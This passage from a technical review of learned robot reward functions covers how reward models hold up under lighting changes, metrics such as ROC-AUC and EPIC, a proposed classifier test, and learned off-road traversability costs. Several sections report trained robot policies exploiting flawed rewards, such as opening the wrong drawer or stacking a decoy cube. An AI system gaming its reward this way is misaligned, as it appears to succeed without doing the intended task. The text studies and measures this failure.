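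A few successes recorded after dark might not reveal the problem. If half the images show successes and 5% of those were taken after dark, the classifier with $w = 0.75$ still sorts 97.5% of the images correctly, about the same accuracy as the feeding reward of Tien and colleagues.

### The wrong drawer

Engineers commonly check whether a learned reward separates successes from failures and whether the success rate rises during training. In CriticHack, Luo and colleagues show that a reward can pass both checks and still teach a robot to act on the wrong object. A simulated arm had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet by at least 54 millimetres. If it failed and instead pulled the upper drawer more than 20 millimetres further out, the attempt counted as a wrong-object failure. The simulator recorded the drawer positions, which the reward model could not access.

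Some training runs used Robometer's frozen success probability as the reward, and others used the simulator's measure of task completion. Each run lasted 5,040 episodes. Luo and colleagues also tested the policies on a real arm, with 120 trials for the starting policy and 120 for each reward.

| Outcome | Before training | Trained on Robometer | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation: success | 17.2% | 27.4% | 31.1% |
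| Simulation: wrong drawer | 14.1% | 25.0% | 15.7% |
| Real arm: success | 10.8% | 17.5% | 20.0% |
| Real arm: wrong drawer | 8.3% | 24.2% | 10.0% |

In simulation, training on Robometer raised success by 10.2 percentage points and wrong-object failures by 10.9. The increase in wrong-object failures was 9.2 points larger than when training on the true reward, with a 95% interval of about 5 to 13 points. Three runs with RoboReward gave a similar result. On the real arm, this difference was 14.2 points, with a wide interval of about 4 to 25.

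The first check passes because most failures are easy to recognise. A randomly chosen success outscored a randomly chosen failure 85% of the time, but only 54% of the time when the failure involved the wrong object, close to the 50% expected by chance. Wrong-object failures made up only about a sixth of all failures, so the others kept the overall figure high.

To explain the second result, Luo and colleagues use a standard formula for training that penalises departures from the starting policy $\pi_0$. The best policy under such a penalty is

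$$\pi_\beta(\tau) \propto \pi_0(\tau)\,e^{r(\tau)/\beta},$$

where $\tau$ is a run, $r(\tau)$ its reward and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty. When $\beta$ is large, $e^{r/\beta}$ is close to $1 + r/\beta$, and the share of an outcome $c$ changes by a factor of about

$$1 + \frac{\bar r_c - \bar r}{\beta},$$

where $\bar r_c$ is the average reward for that outcome and $\bar r$ the average over all runs. An outcome becomes more common if it scores above the overall average. Before training, Robometer gave successes an average of 0.64 and wrong-object failures 0.61, while the average over all runs was 0.32. Both outcomes therefore grew at the expense of the remaining failures, which averaged about 0.18. The reward did not have to rank the wrong drawer above the right one for this to happen. With stronger optimisation, in a version of the experiment that kept the main policy network fixed,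 wrong-object failures took over and the success rate fell.

The formula also made correct predictions before training. In a second task, the arm had to stack a red cube on a block next to a decoy cube. The starting policy chose a cube by its position, so stacks of the decoy competed directly with stacks of the target. In one arrangement, Robometer gave decoy stacks an average score of 0.67 and target stacks 0.55, and training raised decoy stacks from 20% to 69%. In two other arrangements, it scored target stacks higher, and training eliminated decoy stacks.

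Luo and colleagues fixed the reward by changing the images that the reward model scored. After each run, the simulator returned every object not named in the instruction to its original place and rendered the frames again for the same model to score. The robot then received no reward for moving the wrong drawer. On the drawer task, wrong-object failures rose by only 1.9 points and success rose by 14.1, close to the results under the true reward.

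Neither this study nor Robometer's online-learning experiment varied the lighting, but the formula applies whatever causes a wrong score. If glare raises the scores of half-seated plugs above the average for the robot's other attempts, training should make half-seated plugs more common, even if fully seated plugs score higher still.

### Does a reward survive a change better than a policy?

A common argument for learning rewards is that they should outlast the policies trained on them. When a new lamp makes the old policy fail, the reward can still identify success, and the robot can use it to practise in the new light. The argument has three premises:

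1. The goal is the same before and after the change.
2. The reward is simpler than the policy, so it carries over more easily.
3. The learned reward captured the goal itself, and not something that merely accompanied success in the training data.

The first premise holds for appearance-only changes but not for task-relevant ones, such as rain on clay.

The second is plausible when the reward and the policy both have access to the true state. Whether a plug is seated is a single fact, while seating it takes a long series of movements. A reward computed from camera images must first extract that fact from the pixels, and it may also need information that the policy can do without. In a separate test on the feeding task, Tien and colleagues hid the food on the spoon from the robot's policy. Training on the true reward still gave 99% success. Training on a learned reward gave 97% success when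 the reward could observe the food and 4% when it could not. On PAKT's arm, the policy receives the position of the hand as well as the camera images, while the success classifier scores only images. A change in light could therefore harm the reward more than the policy, though nobody has tested this on that arm.

Three groups of experiments bear on the third premise, and on the argument as a whole.

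### Fine-tuning a policy on predicted rewards

Wang, Fang and Hager (2024) apply this argument in *Adapting Image-based RL Policies via Predicted Rewards* and add two reasons to expect the reward to hold up better than the policy. First, a policy's errors accumulate, because one wrong movement puts the robot in an unfamiliar position where the next is more likely to be wrong. Second, some errors in the reward are harmless. If a changed image turns the true reward $r$ into $kr+b$ with $k>0$, the best policy stays the same. This holds only if the robot cannot lengthen or shorten the episode, as the earlier example of the idling robot showed. The simulated tasks in this study meet that condition.

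Their method trains a policy on the true reward and also trains a network to predict this reward from the image and the action. The appearance of the scene then changes, and the true reward is no longer available. The frozen reward network's predictions guide further training of the policy in the new scene. In the hardest simulated test, moving video replaced the background. The table gives the average total reward over 20 episodes for each of four training seeds. The middle column shows a rival method that also trains in the new scene but learns to predict its own actions instead of using a reward.

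| Task | Original policy | Adapted without a reward | Adapted with predicted rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balance a pole on a cart | 303 | 254 | 860 |
| Swing the pole up | 376 | 181 | 510 |
| Spin an object with a finger | 151 | 97 | 193 |
| Make a two-legged walker stand | 849 | 769 | 904 |
| Make it walk | 377 | 541 | 560 |
| Make it run | 171 | 174 | 154 |

Predicted rewards improved five of the six policies, but the gains varied widely, and on the walking task the rival method did almost as well. Wang and colleagues suggest that the reward predictions for running were so inaccurate that they misled the policy. In a second benchmark, which changed colours and camera position as well as the background, the gain was largest at a moderately high level of distortion, at about 70%. It shrank at the highest level, where the reward predictions also became less accurate.

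The researchers also moved a policy from simulation to a real arm that had to reach a red disc on a table. The success rate rose from 52% to 68% over 25 attempts, a difference of four successes that could easily be chance. None of the tests changed the lighting alone. Together, the tests suggest that a reward can remain useful after a moderate change in appearance but can make a policy worse after a large one.

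### Rewards from demonstrations

Szot, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *BC-IRL*, examined rewards that come from inverse reinforcement learning. A widespread approach, maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, minimises

$$-R(\tau^e) + \log Z,$$

where $R(\tau^e)$ is the reward of a demonstrated run and $Z$ adds up $e^{R}$ over all possible runs. The loss falls when demonstrated runs score high and all others score low. In a simple example, four demonstrations led from different starting points to a goal in the centre of a square. The resulting reward was high only along the four tracks. An agent that started somewhere else got no indication of where the goal was.

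BC-IRL evaluates a reward by the policy it produces. The robot trains with the current reward for a few steps. The algorithm then compares the policy's actions with the expert's in the demonstrated situations and adjusts the reward so that the next round of training brings them closer. Because the robot explores while it trains, the reward must also guide it usefully in situations outside the demonstrations. In the simple example, the learned reward increased towards the goal from all directions.

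On two simulated robot tasks, Szot and colleagues report more than twice the success rate of earlier methods in difficult new settings. Policies trained on the new reward also generalised more than twice as well as policies that copied the demonstrations. This supports the claim that a reward can carry over to new settings better than a policy, although the copied policies had no practice. The new settings had different starting points and goals but looked the same, so the experiments did not test changes in lighting.

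### Reusing a reward to train a new policy

*On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney, Duan and colleagues, 2023) shows that it can be misleading to judge a learned reward by the policy trained alongside it, as researchers often do. In the method they studied, the policy produces runs, a simulated judge compares them, and the comparisons update the reward. This cycle repeats, so when the policy discovers a behaviour that the reward overrates, later comparisons can correct the mistake. McKinney and colleagues froze the finished reward and used it to train new policies from scratch, without further corrections.

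McKinney and colleagues ran their main test on a simulated running robot. They trained the original policy for a total of between one and eight million steps while keeping the number of comparisons the same. For each training length, they learned ten rewards and trained five new policies on each. Longer training made the original policy better but the new policies worse. The researchers suspect that the original policy produced mostly good runs when trained for longer, so the reward was learned from few examples of how a new policy gets from bad behaviour to good.

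A smaller test shows how such a reward can fail. An agent earned the true reward by staying in one of two connected rooms. The original policy rarely entered the other room, so the comparisons provided little information about it, and the learned reward sometimes had false peaks there. Some new policies went to the peaks and earned almost no true reward. Averaging five separately trained reward networks lowered these peaks, and every new policy then did at least as well as the original one. The original policies performed about the same with one network as with five, so the problem could not be detected from their performance.

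PAKT's frozen classifier faces the same risk whenever it is used to train a new policy. An untrained arm may hold its hand in positions the operator never recorded, with shadows and reflections the classifier has never processed.

In work from 2026, frozen rewards carried over to new conditions with mixed results. Robometer's reward model needed no further training to improve π0 in the bowl task. The reward model transferred better than the policy there, but the two had learned from different data, and RoboReward was much less reliable in the same scene. In CriticHack's stacking task, a single frozen reward made decoy stacks far more common in one arrangement of the cubes and eliminated them in two others. Whether a reward still works after a change therefore depends partly on which mistakes the policy makes in the new conditions and how the reward scores them.

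## How robustness is tested, and results from indoor robots

The basic test of robustness is to have the reward function score the same execution under two conditions. For example, one recording might show an arm pressing a memory module into its slot under a ceiling lamp, and another might show the same movements in dim light. The movements and the module's final position are the same in both, so the correct reward is the same at every moment. Any difference between the scores is an error caused by the light.

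Scoring a fixed recording keeps the robot's behaviour constant, so it is more informative than comparing different attempts in different light. The attempts in one session may be harder to judge than those in another. If the robot repeats the task in the new light, its policy may also move the arm differently, so the new score reflects the changed behaviour as well as the changed image.

The recordings must include failures as well as successes, because a function that gives every image the same score would pass a test that checks only whether scores stay the same. For changes that affect the task, the tester instead compares cases where the correct reward differs by a known amount and checks whether the score changes to match. Most indoor lighting changes affect only appearance, so indoor tests mainly check whether the score stays the same when the lighting changes.

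### Which measure suits which use

The simplest measure is the relative reward change,

$$\Delta = \frac{|\bar r' - \bar r|}{|\bar r|},$$

where $\bar r$ is the average score over a run in the original light and $\bar r'$ the average in the new light. It is relevant when a robot trains on a graded reward, since the size of the score then matters. But the percentage depends on where the scale has its zero. A rise from 0.2 to 0.3 is a change of 50%. If the designer adds 1 to every score, the same rise goes from 1.2 to 1.3 and counts as 8%. To compare models fairly, a tester can divide the shift by the gap between the average success and the average failure instead. Averages can also hide errors, for example when the new light raises the scores early in a run and lowers them later.

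Order agreement is the share of pairs of runs that the function ranks the same way under both lighting conditions. It suits reward functions used to choose between candidate actions or filter recordings. If an archive mixes lighting conditions, runs also need to be compared across them, because the function may rank a failure in bright light above a success in dim light. A function can also rank runs consistently but wrongly, so its ranking needs to be checked against the correct order. *Video-Language Critic* (Alakuijala, McLean and colleagues, 2024) did this with 19 simulated scenes. In each scene, several runs started from the same arrangement of objects, and only one grasped the object named in the instruction. The best version of the paper's reward model ranked that run first in 88% of the scenes.

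ROC-AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting half. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. Alakuijala and colleagues found that such classification measures poorly indicate whether a model follows a task's progress, since the model can match many videos to their instructions just by recognising the objects. ROC-AUC also does not account for the threshold at which a robot receives its reward.

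The false positive rate is the share of failed attempts that the classifier accepts, and the false negative rate is the share of successes that it rejects. Both depend on the threshold, so they are the relevant measures for yes-or-no rewards, automatic stopping and alarms. A tester should report them separately for each lighting condition. For example, the made-up classifier with the brightness term scores every fully inserted plug above every half-inserted one in the same lighting, so its ROC-AUC is 1 in both bright and dark images. At PAKT's threshold, however, it accepts all the half-inserted plugs in bright images and rejects all the fully inserted ones in dark images. Pooling the bright and dark images lowers the ROC-AUC to 0.75 but doesn't reveal which error occurs in which lighting.

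| Measure | Main use of the reward | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Relative reward change | graded reward during training | shifts that cancel within a run |
| Order agreement | choosing candidates, filtering recordings | an order that is wrong in both lights |
| ROC-AUC for each light | separating successes from failures by rank | scores that cross a fixed threshold |
| False positive and false negative rates for each light | yes-or-no rewards, stopping, alarms | shifts that stay on one side of the threshold |

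### Distances between reward functions

Some differences between reward functions have no effect on which policy is best. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, proposed a distance called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison) that leaves these out. It first puts each reward into a standard form:

$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + E\left[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\right].$$

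Here $s'$ is the state after action $a$, while $S$ and $S'$ are states and $A$ an action, all drawn at random and independently of each other. This step cancels any term of the form $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$, the form that Tan and colleagues used for their progress reward. The distance is then

$$\sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}},$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the two standardised rewards over a chosen set of transitions. It is 0 for equivalent rewards and 1 for opposite ones. A tester could compare a function's scores in two lights this way, or compare each set with the true reward in a simulator. EPIC also gives an upper limit on regret, which a percentage change in the score does not.

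Because EPIC draws states at random, a plug might be in mid-air in one state and fully seated in the next, with only a single small movement between them. A learned reward function that scores pairs of images or short clips was not trained on such jumps, so its outputs for them are arbitrary, but EPIC includes them in its averages. Wulfe, Balakrishna and colleagues (2022) showed in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* that these values can make EPIC ineffective for comparing learned rewards.

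An alternative, DARD (Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance), draws next states from an approximate model of how the robot and its surroundings move, so most of the transitions resemble those in the training data. For a reward function that reads camera images, the model would have to predict images, including their shadows and highlights. A lighting test also uses unfamiliar images on purpose, and DARD cannot guarantee that a reward function trained in one light gives sensible values in another.

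EPIC is much simpler for a classifier that scores one image at a time. The standard form subtracts the average score, and the distance depends only on the correlation between the scores under the two lighting conditions. A correlation of 0.9 gives a distance of 0.22. But if a lamp lowers every score by the same amount, the distance is zero, even if no success reaches the threshold any more. Unless the comparison includes the state after the episode ends, EPIC also ignores a constant added at every step, which can make a robot idle when success ends the episode. Neither distance can therefore replace error rates at the threshold the robot uses.

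### Four ways to change the light

Testers can produce the second condition by editing recorded images, re-rendering a simulation, relighting real video, or changing the lamps in the room.

| Method | What stays the same | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Digital filter | every object and movement | new shadows and highlights, the camera's own response |
| Simulator re-rendering | the exact simulated state | real materials and, usually, camera processing |
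| Relit video | the recorded movement | light that the software reconstructs wrongly |
| Real lamps, exposure locked | the scene, if nothing moves | the automatic correction in normal use |
| Real lamps, exposure free | the scene, if nothing moves | a separate measure of the reward function's own sensitivity |

A digital filter changes the stored pixel values, for example by multiplying them all by 0.5 or adding green. This takes almost no effort, so a tester can apply it to thousands of successes and failures. But a filter can't recover information the camera didn't record. If a window saturates at 255, halving the stored values turns it a uniform grey, whereas less daylight might reveal the window frame. A filter over the whole image also leaves shadows in place, while a lamp on the other side of the bench would move them.

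A simulator can replay the same positions with a different lamp and compute the new shadows correctly. It also records whether the plug is seated, so the test needs no manual labels. *SAFECAST* changes the light this way for its failure detector. But many simulators leave out the camera's automatic corrections, so they can exaggerate the effect of a drop in light, as Cowling suggested.

Relighting software estimates the shapes and materials in a real recording and renders them under a new lamp. The result keeps the real objects and movements, but the software may smooth over the half-millimetre gap that separates a failure from a success. The original label might then be wrong for the relit image, so someone has to check the relit images of near misses.

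Testing with real lamps produces real shadows, highlights and camera noise, but the scene is hard to repeat because a robot never makes exactly the same contact twice. For a classifier that scores single images, the operator can park the arm and photograph the same still scene under each lamp. Video is harder to test, and the tester has to compare many separate runs instead.

Testing with the exposure locked shows how the reward function responds to darker images. If the camera can adjust its exposure, the test shows how the camera and the function perform together. The results can differ greatly, since the mean brightness of images from Cowling's front camera fell by only 3% when the room light fell by a factor of 11.5. Readers therefore can't tell how much the images changed in a test if the exposure setting isn't reported.

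### DiTaR's lighting test

The most direct comparison of reward functions under changed light comes from Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Task-Relevant Latent Dynamics for Reward Modeling*. Their reward model, DiTaR, compresses a clip of five frames into a short code that should keep only what matters for the task. A second network predicts this code from the preceding frames and the instruction. If $e_t$ is the prediction error, the clip gets the score $\phi_t = e^{-e_t}$, and the reward is

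$$r_t = \phi_t - \phi_{t-4}.$$

A positive reward means that the video has come to fit the learned course of the task better than it did four steps before.

Li and colleagues scored expert videos from MetaWorld, a set of simulated arm tasks, and from real robots. They changed the lighting heavily or turned the camera by 8 degrees. In a separate test, they shuffled chunks of the videos, which leaves each frame intact but destroys the order of the task. The comparison included three earlier reward models: ReWiND, which estimates progress; VIPER, which measures how probable a video is under a prediction network; and Diffusion Reward, which uses the uncertainty of a network that generates video.

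| Change in reward | DiTaR | ReWiND | Diffusion Reward | VIPER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy lighting change, simulated | 19.4% | 30.1% | 39.3% | 49.7% |
| Heavy lighting change, real videos | 1.6% | 10.2% | 21.0% | 29.5% |
| Camera turned 8°, simulated | 28.3% | 55.0% | 44.7% | 40.9% |
| Camera turned 8°, real videos | 4.3% | 30.0% | 34.7% | 16.1% |
| Chunks shuffled, simulated | −28.9% | −15.9% | +0.5% | −9.3% |
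| Chunks shuffled, real videos | −7.0% | +19.1% | −1.6% | −11.8% |

For light and camera, the table gives the size of the change without its sign, and smaller is better. Shuffling should lower the reward.

DiTaR's reward changed least under the new lighting in both sets of videos, but the percentages alone are weak evidence because the four models use different scales. Dividing the effect of lighting by the effect of shuffling removes this problem, since both percentages for a model have the same denominator. In simulation, the lighting change moved DiTaR's reward about two thirds as much as shuffling did. For VIPER, lighting had more than five times the effect of shuffling. On the real videos, the ratios were about 0.2 for DiTaR and 2.5 for VIPER. By this measure too, DiTaR is less sensitive to lighting than VIPER, although the effect in simulation was still substantial.

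Training data may explain part of DiTaR's advantage. Real robot recordings made up 95% of its training videos and came from three large collections with different robots and camera positions. The rival models learned from expert videos of the particular simulated tasks. The test compares whole systems, so it cannot show how much of the difference comes from DiTaR's compressed code.

Li and colleagues do not specify how they changed the light or how many videos they scored in this test. They also do not state whether the percentages refer to $\phi_t$ or to the difference $r_t$, which matters because a steady dimming that lowers every $\phi_t$ equally would cancel in the difference. All the videos in the lighting test came from experts, so the results give no false positive rate, and a model that scored these successes consistently could still score a half-finished task as complete in glare.

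Another test changed only the camera, using simulated tasks from the ManiSkill benchmark. At angles from 4 to 32 degrees, ReWiND's reward changed between about 4 and 11 times as much as DiTaR's. Switching to a second camera changed DiTaR's reward by 3.2% and ReWiND's by 18.5%. These results are weak evidence of how the models handle lighting changes, because on the real videos in the table, VIPER was the second steadiest model when the camera turned and the least steady when the lighting changed.

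DiTaR also produced better policies than the methods it was compared with, averaging a 94.3% success rate on 12 MetaWorld tasks, against 65.2% for ReWiND. But the lighting stayed the same in those experiments, and the robots also received the simulator's success reward. No one has yet tested whether DiTaR's steadier scores help a robot learn when the lighting changes.

### Training in a darkened simulation

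An older test measured how darkened images affect training. Alakuijala and colleagues' Video-Language Critic is a reward model, built on CLIP, that scores how well a video matches a written instruction. They trained it on about 1,600 successful and 1,300 failed videos of 40 MetaWorld tasks. Simulated arms then used it to learn six tasks that were not in its training data. For the robustness test, Alakuijala and colleagues lowered the scene's brightness setting from 0.3 to 0.01 and added random noise to every pixel.

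Training was somewhat worse on two of the six tasks and unaffected on the other four. As in the MARVL experiments, the policies received the simulator's state instead of images, so the darkness could affect them only through the reward.

The policies also had a source of reward that did not depend on lighting. At every step, the reward was the critic's score plus 50 times the simulator's own success signal, which is 1 when the task is done and 0 otherwise, and is correct in any light. Policies trained on the success signal alone succeeded in 41% of attempts on these six tasks, compared with 72% when the critic's score was added in normal light. So some of the policies would still have been able to learn even if darkness had made the critic useless.

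Alakuijala and colleagues also subtracted the first score of each episode from all later ones and rescaled the rewards during training. If the darkness lowered all scores by a constant amount, the subtraction removed the error before it reached the policy. A classifier with a fixed threshold, like PAKT's, lacks this protection. The result therefore supports only the claim that, on four tasks, a normalised progress score remained useful enough in the dark when combined with a perfect success signal. Brightness and noise changed together, so it is unclear which of them caused the losses on the other two tasks.

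### Glare on one run, noise on many pairs

*RARM* tested added glare and a green tint on a single run, taken from the hardest of its real tasks, in which two arms fold a shirt in three stages. It shows the result as curves, without numbers. The tint imitates a white-balance error, but neither the tint nor the glare changes where shadows fall.

The curves also show less than they seem to, because RARM's estimate of progress can only rise or stay the same. It stays the same when the model's confidence in a match is low. Glare could therefore delay the estimate or raise it too soon, but could not lower it.

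The same paper includes a failed folding attempt, and adding the same glare to that video would have been a stronger test. In unedited video, RARM gave the failed run half as much reward as a successful one, while the four rival models gave it between 82% and 97% as much. If the glare raised RARM's ratio towards 100%, the model would no longer recognise failure, even though its curve for the successful run stayed straight. *RARM* also trained real arms under lighting that varied from run to run. After 90 training episodes, the arms succeeded in 23 to 29 of 30 attempts, depending on the task. The paper does not break these figures down by lighting, so they do not show whether the reward was less accurate in some conditions.

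Ji and colleagues tested far more cases, but with noise instead of light. Their benchmark, RoboPulse, contains 1,800 pairs of moments from robot and human manipulation. A reward model has to decide whether the second moment shows more progress than the first or less. Both answers occur equally often, so guessing gets half of them right. The noise test replaces an image $I$, with pixel values from 0 to 1, by

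$$\tilde I = (1-\alpha)I + \alpha\,\epsilon,$$

where $\epsilon$ is random noise with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. At $\alpha = 0.10$, the noise has a standard deviation of about 25 steps on the usual scale of 0 to 255.

| Model | No noise | $\alpha = 0.05$ | $\alpha = 0.10$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robo-Dopamine | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| VLAC | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.66 |
| CLIP, comparing images | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
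| RoboReward | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.16 |

The figures are shares of correct answers, averaged over four kinds of recording. Robo-Dopamine is the model of Tan and colleagues, VLAC estimates changes in progress, and the CLIP entry is the smaller of two versions. Robo-Dopamine remained the most accurate but lost eight percentage points at the higher noise level. Its accuracy fell the most on videos of human hands, from 0.81 to 0.68. CLIP's accuracy hardly changed because it was already close to chance. Ji and colleagues attribute RoboReward's low accuracy to its five grades, which are too coarse to distinguish moments that differ only slightly.

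The noise imitates one effect of a dark room, where a camera that raises its gain also amplifies noise. The formula also multiplies the original image by $1-\alpha$, so at $\alpha = 0.10$ the average pixel value drops by about 10%. A camera with fixed exposure would record roughly the same drop if the light fell by a fifth. The test does not include shadows, highlights or coloured light. Robo-Dopamine's accuracy without noise was lower in this test than in the main results on the same benchmark, where it averaged about 0.93 over the same four kinds of recording. The drop in accuracy within the noise test is therefore more informative than the absolute scores.

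### What the benchmarks cover

Liang and colleagues built another benchmark, RRM-Bench-1K, from 1,117 videos of real robots. It tests 27 reward models on four kinds of misleading evidence. The robot moves but nothing happens to the object, the object is in the wrong place, the robot succeeds but later undoes its success, or the recording lacks the camera view needed to judge the outcome. None of the four tests a change in lighting on its own.

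The missing views are the most similar to poor lighting, because darkness or glare can also hide the detail a model needs. No model in the study gave a warning when the view it needed was missing. This suggests that current reward models may also give no warning when they score an image too dark to judge, but the study did not test that.

Liang and colleagues also compare 13 benchmarks for robot reward models, including their own, in a table of five properties. These cover natural failures, marked losses of progress, grades for partial success, paired camera views and narrower versions of a task, but not lighting. One benchmark, RoboRMBench, uses 2,390 recorded runs to test whether a reward stays the same when someone rewords the instruction, but no entry describes an equivalent test for changed lighting. PRIMO Bench measures progress "under task and scene shift", which could include changes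 in light, so the table does not rule out such a test.

Researchers know much more about the robustness of policies than about that of learned reward functions. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested several current policies in simulation while separately varying seven conditions, including light, background and camera position. Success fell from 95% to below 30% under modest changes in the camera's position or the robot's starting pose. A benchmark for reward functions could use the same scenes, but the functions would have to score fixed executions, including failures.

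### A test for a success classifier

None of the four reward tests above reports a false positive or false negative rate under a different lamp. An adequate test for a classifier like PAKT's would measure both in a real room. An operator would place a memory module in its slot, park the arm where it normally is when the classifier scores the result, and photograph the scene under five kinds of light without touching the module or the arm. One would be the light used in the training recordings, and the others could be a dim lamp, a warm lamp, a strong lamp from the side and direct sun. The order of the lights should be random, so that slow camera drift does not always affect the same one.

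Half the placements are seated modules and half are near misses, such as a module that sticks out by half a millimetre or sits crooked. The operator measures the gap with a gauge, because the glare that affects the classifier would also affect a label taken from the photograph. The main results use free exposure, as in normal operation. A second photograph with locked exposure helps explain any errors. A repeat photograph in the original light shows how often camera noise alone changes the classifier's output.

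The number of placements needed depends on the smallest effect worth detecting. Suppose the classifier accepts 2% of near misses in the original light and 7% in a new one. This difference matters early in training, when an arm may succeed in only 5% of attempts. If all its failures were near misses and the classifier recognised every success, false successes would make up 28% of the rewards in the original light and 57% in the new one.

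Because each near miss appears in both lights, only the placements on which the classifier changes its answer carry information about the difference. The required number is approximately

$$n = \frac{\left(z_\alpha\sqrt{d} + z_\beta\sqrt{d-\delta^2}\right)^2}{\delta^2},$$

where $\delta$ is the difference in the false positive rate and $d$ the share of near misses that get different answers in the two lights. Here $\delta = 0.05$. If 6% of near misses pass only in the new light and 1% only in the old one, $d = 0.07$. A chance of 80% of detecting the difference gives $z_\beta = 0.84$. Dividing the usual 5% risk of a false alarm among four new lights gives $z_\alpha = 2.50$. The result is 310 near misses.

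Using separate near misses for each light would require about 380 per light, or 1,900 for all five, so pairing saves most of the work. Under the same assumptions, testing for missed successes requires another 310 seated modules. With 620 placements, five lights and two exposure settings, the operator takes 6,200 photographs, plus the repeats. At two minutes per placement, the work takes about 21 hours. If the classifier accepts none of the 310 near misses in some light, the 95% upper limit on its false positive rate there is about 1%.

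The 310 near misses must be separate placements, because ten frames of one crooked module mostly repeat the same information. If the classifier's errors on frames of the same placement have a correlation of 0.5, ten frames from each of 31 placements provide only about as much information as 56 independent frames.

Even this test covers only the near misses that the operator thought of, and a policy in training can find others. A short training run under each light would be a useful second stage. The operator would check every attempt that the classifier accepted and count the false successes, as *Robometer* did for the 51 success signals from RoboReward. If false successes make up a growing share of accepted attempts as training continues, the policy is learning to exploit the classifier under that light.

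## Navigation costs across weather and seasons outdoors

Weather often changes the correct cost of crossing a piece of ground outdoors, whereas a change in lighting indoors usually leaves the correct reward unchanged. *FoMo* (Boxan, Jeanson et al., 2026) describes earlier field tests in which a robot got stuck in a mud pit that had been frozen in winter. A cost map learned in winter would have correctly rated the pit as firm ground, but that rating would have been wrong once the pit thawed.

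Engineers learn such costs mainly from recordings of human driving or from measurements that the robot makes as it crosses the ground.

### Costs from human driving

Inverse reinforcement learning looks for costs under which the driver's route comes out as the cheapest. Triest, Shaban and colleagues (2026), in *TravSUITE*, apply it to a full-size all-terrain vehicle in these steps:

1. A person drives the vehicle while it records lidar scans, camera images and its own motion. The software cuts the drive into 50-metre segments and treats the end of each segment as the goal.
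2. A neural network assigns a cost to every cell in a map of the surroundings.
3. A planner searches for the cheapest route to the goal. A route's total is the sum of its cell costs plus a penalty for ending far from the goal.
4. The algorithm compares the planner's route with the driver's. In effect, it changes the cost $C$ of each cell $x$ to

$$C(x) - \eta\,[N_{\text{driver}}(x) - N_{\text{planner}}(x)],$$

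where $N$ counts how often a route visits the cell and $\eta$ is a small step size.

5. The change goes into the network's weights, so cells with similar features elsewhere get cheaper or dearer too. The cycle then starts again.

Suppose the driver avoids a wet hollow by taking a firm bank around it. If all costs start equal, the planner drives straight through the hollow. The update then raises the hollow's cost and lowers the bank's. Once the planner also takes the bank, its path matches the driver's and the costs stop changing. The hollow's cost therefore only has to be high enough to make this detour worthwhile, and it does not measure how deep the mud is. If a fallen tree later doubles the length of the detour, the planner may drive through the mud.

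Running a planner in every round of training restricts which planners an engineer can use. Viswanath, Sanchez and colleagues (2025), in *Trailblazer*, use a modified version of A*, a standard route-search algorithm, that passes errors in the route back to the cost map. Viswanath, Gregory and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Traversability for Long Horizon Off-Road Navigation*, remove the planner from training. They collected 1,130 km of public GPS tracks and matched them with satellite images and aerial lidar. They treated ground close to a track as passable and all other ground as unknown, not impassable. On seven real routes, a robot using the resulting map travelled 5.5% further than a human driver, compared with 13.9% for a robot that planned with its local sensors alone. But a GPS track shows only that some vehicle got through on the day of the recording, so a track across a streambed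 that was dry in August is no evidence that the streambed is passable in April.

### Costs from contact with the ground

A robot can also produce its own labels. Its camera records the ground ahead, and a few seconds later the robot drives over that ground and measures how the crossing went. Software then finds the pixels that showed that ground in the earlier image and labels them with the measurement. A network trained on enough of these pairs can predict the measurement for ground the robot has not yet touched.

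The measurement is often vibration. *How Does It Feel?* (2022) uses the strength of vertical acceleration at frequencies from 1 to 30 hertz, according to *Learning-based Traversability Costmap for Autonomous Off-road Navigation* (2024). On one test course, a robot using the learned costs usually took a dirt path around a patch of grass, but it drove straight over the grass every time when its map registered only tall obstacles. It made five runs with each cost map.

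Xie, Yun and colleagues (2025), in *Mars Traversability Prediction*, combine three signals for a planetary rover:

$$c = \text{rms}(a) + \bar\omega + \text{rms}\!\left(\frac{\Delta a}{\Delta s}\right).$$

Here $a$ is the acceleration, $\bar\omega$ the average rate of rotation, and $\Delta a/\Delta s$ the change in acceleration per metre travelled. The root mean square (rms) is an average that gives large values more weight. Measuring changes per metre instead of per second makes the label less sensitive to the rover's speed.

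In simulated Martian terrain, removing the colour from the camera images made little difference to this model's predictions. Thinning the lidar data raised the average error from 0.078 to 0.092 on a scale from 0 to 1. Xie and colleagues suggest that the labels mostly reflect the shape of the ground and that the training data were not very diverse. A cost map based on shape should remain accurate when the light changes, but it will contain little information about grip. The simulator also treated all the ground as rigid, so the rover could not sink.

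Slip is a more direct measure of grip. For a wheel of radius $r$ that turns at rate $\omega$ while the robot moves at speed $v$,

$$\text{slip} = 1 - \frac{v}{\omega r}.$$

If the wheels turn fast enough for 1 metre per second but the robot moves at only 0.8, the slip is 0.2. A related label compares the robot's actual velocity with its commanded velocity. This label also works for legged robots and accounts for speed lost to other causes, such as dense undergrowth.

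### What goes out of date

Both methods produce a function that turns sensor data into a cost. In a new season, this function may wrongly change the cost of firm ground because the grass has turned brown, or fail to raise the cost of a track that a thaw has softened.

Contact measurements do not depend on how the terrain looks. A wheel that slips in November produces a high slip reading whatever colour the grass is. A robot that keeps driving therefore collects up-to-date labels, but only for the ground it crosses and the property it measures.

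A route recorded as a human demonstration reflects the driver's judgment of the conditions that day, so someone has to drive again after the weather changes. But the route can also reflect preferences that wheel sensors cannot measure, such as keeping off a newly sown field.

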